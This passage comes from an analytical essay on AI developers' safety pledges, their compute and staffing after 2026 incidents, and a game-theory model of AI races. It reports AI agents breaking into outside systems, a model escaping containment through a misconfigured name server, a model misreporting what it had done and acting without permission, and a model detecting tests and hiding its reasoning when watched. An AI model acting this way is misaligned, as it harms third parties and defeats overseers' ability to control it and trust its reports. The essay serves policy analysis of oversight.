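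Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that summer that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. OpenAI uses that term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers a wider group than the Superalignment team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists the cofounder John Schulman among those who left. Kokotajlo described the departures as people individually giving up. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so the research did not end with the Superalignment team.

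The groups that OpenAI created next had other purposes. A safety and security committee, set up in May 2024, makes recommendations on critical safety decisions but isn't a research group. In September 2024 the company formed a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later disbanded the team, transferred its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". A seven-person team promoting the company's mission could not have replaced a technical program that had been promised a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute.

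### Promises that depend on rivals

The 20% pledge did not mention competitors, but other promises include a condition about rivals. An early one was a clause in OpenAI's charter, which Amodei championed while he worked there. It required OpenAI to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and to assist it instead. Tech Brew reports, from the New Yorker's account of Amodei's notes, that he discovered in 2019 that an investment deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger. Amodei now runs a competing company, and the notes give only his side. If they are accurate, OpenAI signed away control of its most demanding promise to an investor with a strong interest in OpenAI winning.

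OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability for that risk without comparable safeguards. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to a changing frontier. The *Preparedness Framework* itself explains that a rival's unsafe release could raise the level of risk in the world so much that OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm than before.

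The reasoning works best for misuse, because blocking dangerous instructions on ChatGPT stops very little if a would-be attacker can get them from a rival's unprotected model. It works badly for misalignment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a competitor with equally reckless agents would have added a second source of attacks without making that attack any less harmful. The clause nevertheless covers every type of risk that the framework tracks, including AI that improves itself.

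OpenAI attached conditions. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and publish information to support that claim.

Requiring OpenAI to stay more careful than a rival offers little protection. If safeguards were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless competitor at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. If the competitor then fell to 1, OpenAI could fall to 2. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether that condition is met, after an internal advisory group makes a recommendation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the update, concludes that the framework "isn't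 much of a commitment" even apart from this clause, because of how it treats the level of assurance that safeguards must provide.

If OpenAI obeys its own rule to announce changes, outsiders will not need anonymous sources to learn that it has relaxed a safeguard. In the Superalignment case, by contrast, OpenAI could leave the pledge on its website while refusing to provide the chips.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

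Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a stronger promise. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

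The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. An appendix lists the situations in which it would still delay. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them.

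Those two cases leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that situation, where competitive pressure is strongest and a binding commitment would matter most. Most of the window could also pass before either promise applied, because "highly capable" refers to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.0 roughly defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

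Anthropic gave several reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its tests had been ambiguous. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that it is high. Stronger models exist by the time longer laboratory studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but politics shifted toward competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

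Anthropic could have written easy definitions of the higher levels and claimed to comply. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent, and it deserves some credit for announcing the change instead.

Anthropic's most general argument was about competitors. It wrote that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In remarks to TIME that Futurism reproduced, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said Anthropic felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

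This argument holds only if a pause would not slow the others and Anthropic does enough good by staying at the frontier to justify the risk that its own models add. Part of that good is its safety research, which used about 6% of its research compute in the July 2026 sample. Its influence on governments and other companies may matter more, but is much harder to measure. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected a situation in which a careful company stops and reckless ones race ahead, but it concedes in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

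Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models as long as someone else does it first. Both descriptions fit the text. The old pledge allowed Anthropic to withdraw, though many people trusted it as if it were binding.

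Later versions softened the wording without restoring the pledge. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. By version 3.4, in July, the policy said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But every company is already free to pause. The 2023 pledge was valuable because Anthropic told employees, rivals and governments in advance what it would do when pausing was expensive.

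Anthropic did keep some demanding promises. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter protections that its original policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It reports that the policy led it to build better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But it also loosened some requirements. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant risks didn't call for that protection. The argument may be right, but Anthropic had an interest in narrowing a standard it was about to have to meet.

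### Competition, internal conflict or doubts about the research?

Leike and Kokotajlo both blamed OpenAI's turn toward products, which suggests that competition played a role. But a company without rivals would also want to sell products, and those products would also need chips. Another possible explanation is the boardroom fight, which made Sutskever an opponent of the chief executive and left the team without its strongest advocate. However, one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the fight can explain why the shortage got worse after November 2023, but not why the team was short of compute before then.

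OpenAI's leaders may also have thought the research wasn't worth the chips. Altman and Brockman preferred testing current models, and Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" don't match much of traditional AI safety. Goldman notes that prominent researchers outside OpenAI, such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also considered the focus on catastrophic risk overblown. Leaders with these doubts would have cut the budget even without pressure.

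OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets and its record of flex requests could help distinguish between some of these explanations, but OpenAI has published neither. A sharp budget cut right after November 2023 would point to the conflict. If OpenAI refused other research teams' flex requests just as often, a general shortage would be a better explanation than hostility to safety.

Anthropic's case is better evidence about competition because the company named it as a reason. Competition was only part of the explanation, since ambiguous tests and unattainable security would also trouble a developer with no rivals. But that developer could wait for better tests without falling behind competitors.

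These two cases also can't establish how often voluntary pledges fail, because reporters cover broken promises and seldom cover kept ones. Complaints do extend beyond these cases. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post, notes that Google DeepMind released a flagship model weeks before publishing any safety report on it, and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Even a broken promise can do some good. Without its pledge, OpenAI might have given superintelligence alignment no compute, and Anthropic might have built its filters later. No one can observe what either company would have done without its pledge, so the size of that effect is unknown.

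## What did developers do with staff and compute after the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' systems during tests, and in September one of OpenAI's models escaped its containment again. The period from July to early December is the best available test of what frontier developers do when safety becomes urgent and competition continues. The test is biased because these were security failures that harmed or threatened outsiders, and even a developer that cared only about profit would pay to prevent another. Extra spending on security is therefore weaker evidence of how developers would use the window than extra alignment research is.

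| Developer and date | What it did | What the move served | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Mostly security and monitoring | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, by end of August | Moved about 150 product engineers | Security | No announced end |
| OpenAI, September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | Security | 11 days |
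| OpenAI, late September | Canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | Permanent for that version |
| Anthropic, autumn | Moved dozens of technical staff, then began moving over 100 more | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | No announced end |
| Anthropic, November | Postponed pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Barred new frontier models from capabilities research at first | All safety work | 14 days per model, as a trial |

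### Where Anthropic's staff came from

The 150 engineers Anthropic moved in August had worked on products, so the transfer mainly reduced work for customers. The autumn transfers took people from capabilities research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first few dozen came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and inference (running trained models). The next group of more than 100 includes some senior technical leaders. Moving these people reduces a developer's future capabilities more than moving product engineers does.

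Reinforcement learning specialists could also be useful for alignment. Models often learn to cheat because a training task rewards cheating, and someone who has built hundreds of training tasks should be good at finding the faulty ones. Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. It also assesses how major new algorithms would affect safety and monitoring before using them in training. This work should make the next model better behaved, but it does less for the harder problem of supervising a model that understands its work better than its supervisors do.

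Mathur's totals combine alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so they don't show how many people went to alignment. Anthropic's announced results are mostly about security. It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and began replacing outside software with its own. These results may overstate how much of the work went to security rather than alignment, because a company can count repaired vulnerabilities but has no comparable tally for alignment research.

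The transfers raised the staff share immediately, but their effect on the compute share depends on what the transferred staff work on. Securing a cluster takes far fewer chips than retraining models to test a fix for deception. If most of the transfers went to security, the share of research compute may have stayed near July's 6% even though well over a hundred people changed jobs.

### What OpenAI's pauses did to compute

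OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, during which it hardened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to gather evidence that the large model would be aligned.

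On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfigured name server, part of the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Even if both pauses had delayed the same model, the total delay would have been 25 days. The company as a whole lost less time, because researchers used most of the compute freed by August's restrictions on Astra for other models. A pause like this slows the most dangerous research, but it raises safety's share of compute only if safety teams get the idle chips.

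OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first, while a significant number of other Astra jobs stayed paused. Safety work may therefore have taken an unusually large share of Astra's research labor for some weeks, without any change in budgets. That share would have shrunk as the other jobs moved across.

OpenAI also said it was increasing its investment in alignment research. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes new controls during reinforcement learning that discourage deception, attempts to bypass safeguards and "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This alignment work also improves the product. But as with training on flagged cases, the model may only learn to hide these behaviors.

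Other changes became standing rules. Under the policy in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Altman said the company also writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that it can proceed safely, before some reinforcement learning runs that it expects to add a lot of capability. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* quotes him as saying that pacing "will be well worth this cost".

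A standing rule is better evidence of lasting change than a pause. Managers can end a pause once the emergency seems over, but a safety case is due before each run of this kind, even when a rival's launch has made the run urgent. OpenAI still decides whether its case is good enough. Its internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

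### One model withheld, another released

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because of a break-in. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

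OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by canceling the model. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new product to sell. It also kept the base model, which it hoped to reuse for further reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, because customers soon notice an agent that lies about its work. A developer with no interest in catastrophic risk might have canceled it too.

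The release of GPT-6 Astra in early September is a harder case for OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less. OpenAI released the model even though the testers reported that they could not judge its safety. This account comes from a careers nonprofit's podcast that argues for slowing down AI, and the testers may have put their findings more cautiously. Their inability to judge the model's safety also doesn't show that it is dangerous.

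OpenAI withheld a model that did badly on its alignment tests and released one whose results were hard to interpret. The two decisions suggest a worrying rule, which would catch faults that tests can measure but miss a model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Models will probably get better at recognizing tests. The remedy is research into test awareness and into reading a model's real reasons, which is the kind of alignment research the window is meant for. OpenAI says it is developing better ways to measure how far its monitors can rely on a model's reasoning and actions.

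### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced its largest concession, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down enough to get through the most dangerous period. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

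Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and equals the highest estimate of a year's delay in the earlier 100-unit example. The loss will be smaller than six weeks because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. In a note to the essay, Amodei expected that research to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, though index funds were also due to buy them.

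A delay could free a lot of compute for alignment. Suppose the postponed run would have used a third of Anthropic's research compute (an invented figure) and safety work was using 6%. If safety teams got all the compute that the delay freed, they would have 39% for six weeks, and their average over a year would rise to almost 10%. If other capabilities experiments filled the gap, as happened at OpenAI in August, the average would stay at 6%. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how much alignment research it supports.

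A critic of Anthropic objects in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 filing for a stock market listing that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. The critic accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

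According to the filing, the purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. By November, Amodei was also citing alignment. The filing suggests that security came first, though it may have left out alignment because that reason mattered less to investors. Preventing theft protects Anthropic's commercial position as well as the public.

Anthropic kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It then paused new general releases of frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pause could cost revenue, but it serves misuse safeguards, not alignment research.

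### The 14-day wait

After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and he wants lawmakers to require 60 to 90 days. He reasons that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

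Of all the moves in these months, this one comes closest to what the window requires, because it puts the best available model to work on safety first. Its effect depends on how often new models appear. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 came out 48 days apart. If both counted as advancing the frontier and Anthropic kept releasing models at that rate, its newest model would be off capabilities research about 29% of the time.

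The wait slows Anthropic's capabilities research only slightly, because the previous model can continue that work. If the new model made the research 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set it back by about a day and a half. Safety teams may not gain much either. The 14 days begin when training ends, but safety teams can't use the model until Anthropic clears it. If clearance takes ten days, they get it to themselves for four. They also need enough compute to run it at scale, which the rule doesn't provide.

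Anthropic decides which projects count as capabilities research, so the wait, like the safety share, depends on how the company classifies its work. The wait also creates a reason to label projects as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check the labels if they could see what the new model was used for in its first two weeks.

### Did rivals match any of this?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly acted at different times. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic saw no need for one, according to Constantin. But Anthropic had halted its cyber evaluations after its models reached outside systems, and it resumed them by the end of the month. It launched Opus 5.5 two days after the September escape at OpenAI, probably too soon to be a response.

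After OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi proposed that Anthropic, which Opus 5.5 had put ahead, reciprocate by holding back new models at the Opus level or above until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. That didn't necessarily go against his proposal, because Google's autumn releases may have met his condition by then. If they had, the episode shows how quickly a third company can undo restraint between two others.

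Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models in about five weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. The count comes from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The release dates show that rivals' delays hadn't slowed Google's products, but not how the company divided its research compute. It may have expanded safety work without announcing it.

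The evidence on Meta and xAI is thinner. In August, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and in the autumn thezvi listed Meta's new model, Wonder, among the releases that might make pacing harder. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now called SpaceXAI), agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Meta and Musk's company also signed the White House document in which six technology firms promised to police themselves. Neither an endorsement nor a signature shows that a company has changed its budget or schedule.

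In September Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with other companies, though some might not agree, according to unnamed people cited in the Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a joint standards body by early 2027. Hours after Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Those limits would apply to future systems and wouldn't be equivalent to losing six weeks of training now.

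### The people who left

Some safety staff decided these measures weren't enough. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke out that week.

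David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI was probably a bigger loss to safety work. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 frontier launches, including Astra's. The same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to thezvi. A dismissal can have many causes, so it is weaker evidence than a resignation with a published explanation. OpenAI can't quickly replace this experience by transferring engineers from other teams.

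Robinson argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, citing the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. His claim largely fits the record of these months. OpenAI made its main changes, including a "control room" that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, after an attack, an escape or a bad test result. Anthropic's pretraining delay is an exception to this pattern if, as Amodei says, no incident caused it, though it came after a summer of incidents.

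Robinson wants developers to hire people who have kept aircraft and nuclear plants safe, and says that, as far as he knows, he never met one at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, said this criticism was correct. Such experts would strengthen security, monitoring and accident handling, but they have no ready method for making a model honest when nobody is checking.

Robinson thinks developers need new science for that, and he doesn't blame a lack of resources or effort. "I don't think that alignment is an engineering problem," he told the journalist Ezra Klein. If he is right, transferring 100 engineers from reinforcement learning will help alignment less than you might expect, and delays matter more because they give scientists time. But scientists also need compute to run experiments. A shortage of chips reportedly kept OpenAI's Superalignment team from pursuing its most ambitious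 ideas, so more time without more compute could leave the next team in the same position.

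## Why does the basic model of a race predict too little safety?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard" to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how rivals can all want to slow down and still not do it. It reduces an AI race to a few numbers and works out how much safety each team would choose.

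### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended if it wins, so a winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The other teams' AIs are never used.

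A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the team's "enmity" toward the rival. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

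In the model, speed is useful only for winning, so a team with no rivals has no reason to take any risk and would choose full safety. Any choice of less than full safety is therefore due to competition.

### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing safety just below s − L. The rival then wins and gets a payoff of almost s − L, its own chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays when

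s − L > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > L/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of L/e. The disaster risk is 1 − L/e. If L is at least e, the leader can choose full safety and stay first, so the risk is zero. The table uses an enmity of 0.5.

| Lead | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
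| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader and justify it in one sentence. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the formula for the rival and recovers the 2013 result as a special case of a more general model. The rival chooses a safety level of (1 − e) × L/e, which brings it exactly level with the leader. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead plus the rival's safety.

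With a lead of 0.1, a leader that kept its safety at 0.5 would lose. The rival could win with safety just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, while letting the leader win would give it only 0.25. The leader would then cut its own safety to retake the lead, and the rival would cut again. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. The cuts stop when the leader is at 0.2 and the rival at 0.1, because the rival then gets 0.1 whether it overtakes or not.

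The more capable team wins with or without these safety cuts, but they lower its payoff from 1 to 0.2 and the rival's from 0.5 to 0.1. Both would be five times better off with an agreement to be fully safe. But if the leader kept to that agreement, the rival could break it, win with safety just under 0.9 and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers fit this situation well. Each would prefer that everyone slowed down, and Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce a slowdown.

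### More teams and closer races

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how dangerous a race is before anyone knows who is ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race, because teams differ by much more than they could gain by skimping on safety. When μ is low, a weak team can win by taking risks. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average disaster risk falls from 67% when μ is 0.5 to 42% at 1, 23% at 2 and 12% at 4. As μ approaches zero, teams take no precautions.

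For frontier developers, μ depends partly on how much compute safety work takes from capabilities research. If full safety took 5% of research compute, a developer that skipped it would gain little, and careful rivals could easily stay ahead. If it took half, a mediocre developer could overtake a good one by skipping it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest favoring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little reward, though they think people can do little about μ because the technology largely determines it.

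More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters, and that gap shrinks as more teams enter, averaging μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42% for two teams, 53% for three and 67% for five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's charter clause on assisting a rival that was closer to AGI would also have reduced the number of competing teams.

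If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

### Can knowing more about rivals raise the risk?

The paper's most surprising claim is that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. These are the average risks for two teams under three assumptions about what they know.

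| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Of the three cases, the race is safest when no team knows where it stands. Such a team can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race, but it knows that doing so would make a win more dangerous. A team that knows only its own strength cuts safety when it is weak. If every team knows every team's strength, two strong teams that are close will also cut safety, because each can see how little it would take to get ahead.

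In the first row of the paper's formulas, two teams with moderate enmity and a low μ are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. This is an exception to the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other and themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hiding capabilities makes deliberate slowing harder to sustain.

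Frontier developers are somewhere between the last two columns, because they know how rivals' released models perform but not how good the unreleased ones are. The information that raises risk in the 2013 model is about capability, not about how a rival divides its compute, so this result doesn't count against the disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose. A developer that learned its rival was using 20% of its compute for safety would have less reason to cut its own share. The model can't represent that effect, because the teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other.

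### From scores to research compute

The model can be applied to the window if one point of score represents the time that full safety would take. If that is 12 months of research, a lead of 0.25 is three months. With enmity at 0.5, the leader does six months of safety research and its rival does three, so they finish together, with a 50% risk of disaster.

If the problem is harder and full safety would take 24 months, the same three-month lead is only 0.125 on the model's scale. The leader chooses safety of 0.25, which is again six months of work, but the risk is now 75%. Whenever the leader in the model stops short of full safety, the time it spends on safety is its lead divided by its enmity, so it does no more work if it discovers that alignment is twice as hard as it thought.

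Suppose the leader needs 24 months of capabilities research to reach a dangerous level, and progress is proportional to compute. Those six extra months of safety work would take up 20% of its research compute. With a one-month lead, the safety share would be about 8%. Anthropic's 6% safety share for one week in July 2026 would match a lead of about three weeks at an enmity of 0.5, or more than six weeks at an enmity of 1. No one has measured Anthropic's enmity toward its rivals, so a single figure can't confirm or refute the model.

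Plan C in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) has the leading company spend a lead of two to nine months on work against misalignment. In the model, when enmity is 1, the rival spends nothing on safety, so the leader can spend no more than its lead. When enmity is 0.5 and the lead is two months, the rival would spend two months on safety, so the leader could spend four.

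GovAI explains that beyond a fixed minimum, the safeguards in Anthropic's scaling policy depend on the company's lead and on what its rivals do. This is similar to the model, where a leader's safety equals its lead plus its rival's safety. But a team in the model would never keep a fixed minimum.

### Where the model stops fitting

The assumption of a single winner doesn't fit the present market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models, and the company in second place still earns a lot of money, so its enmity should be lower than in a winner-take-all race.

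In Bova and colleagues' version of the model, the winner shares the prize by giving part of it to good causes. Suppose it gives half, and the teams consider such a donation 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses safety of 0.36 instead of 0.2. But developers and governments may expect the prize for the first superintelligence to be far harder to divide than today's market. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that Cold War rivalry drove two countries to the brink of a nuclear war that neither wanted.

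The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes a single winner and so a losing team can't do any harm. In 2026 both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organizations' systems, so trailing developers can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race gets more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions matter more, because each team then bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk.

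The teams in the model also choose only once, and all at the same time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh criticize this for leaving out observation and coordination over time. Real developers make a new choice with every training run, and they can often see what others did. A company could delay one run by six weeks, watch whether its rivals respond, and then decide about the next run. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, if the danger is high enough compared with the extra profit, a firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too, so it doesn't want to cheat but needs to know that the rival has stopped.

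The model also assumes that safety does nothing except slow a team down. This is wrong for safety that customers pay for, such as making a model less likely to lie about its work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) even finds cases in which competition leads firms to invest more in safety. But in the model, product incentives raise the leader's safety only if they support more safety than the rival would have chosen anyway. Suppose the lead is 0.1, enmity is 0.5, and the first 0.05 of safety doesn't slow a team down. The leader still ends up at 0.2, because both teams cut back on safety above 0.05 just as before. If instead the first 0.3 doesn't slow a team down, neither team gains anything by going below 0.3, and the leader can choose 0.4.

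The basic model's biggest gap for studying the window is that it assumes nothing changes during the race. In the model, full safety always lowers a developer's score by one point, but the window matters because AI agents could make alignment research much faster. If agents did 12 months of alignment work in three, a three-month lead would be enough for full safety at any enmity. A developer might then reasonably do little alignment work early and much more later. But developers could also use this reasoning as an excuse to postpone alignment indefinitely, and it fails if the late work needs years of human review or if the agents doing it aren't trustworthy.

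Real developers also learn about the danger as they go. In the model, every team knows its exact probability of disaster, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't calculate theirs. An accident could change their estimates and how much they are willing to give up for safety. Their leaders may disagree about the risk, which teams in the model never do.

### What would show that a real race works this way?

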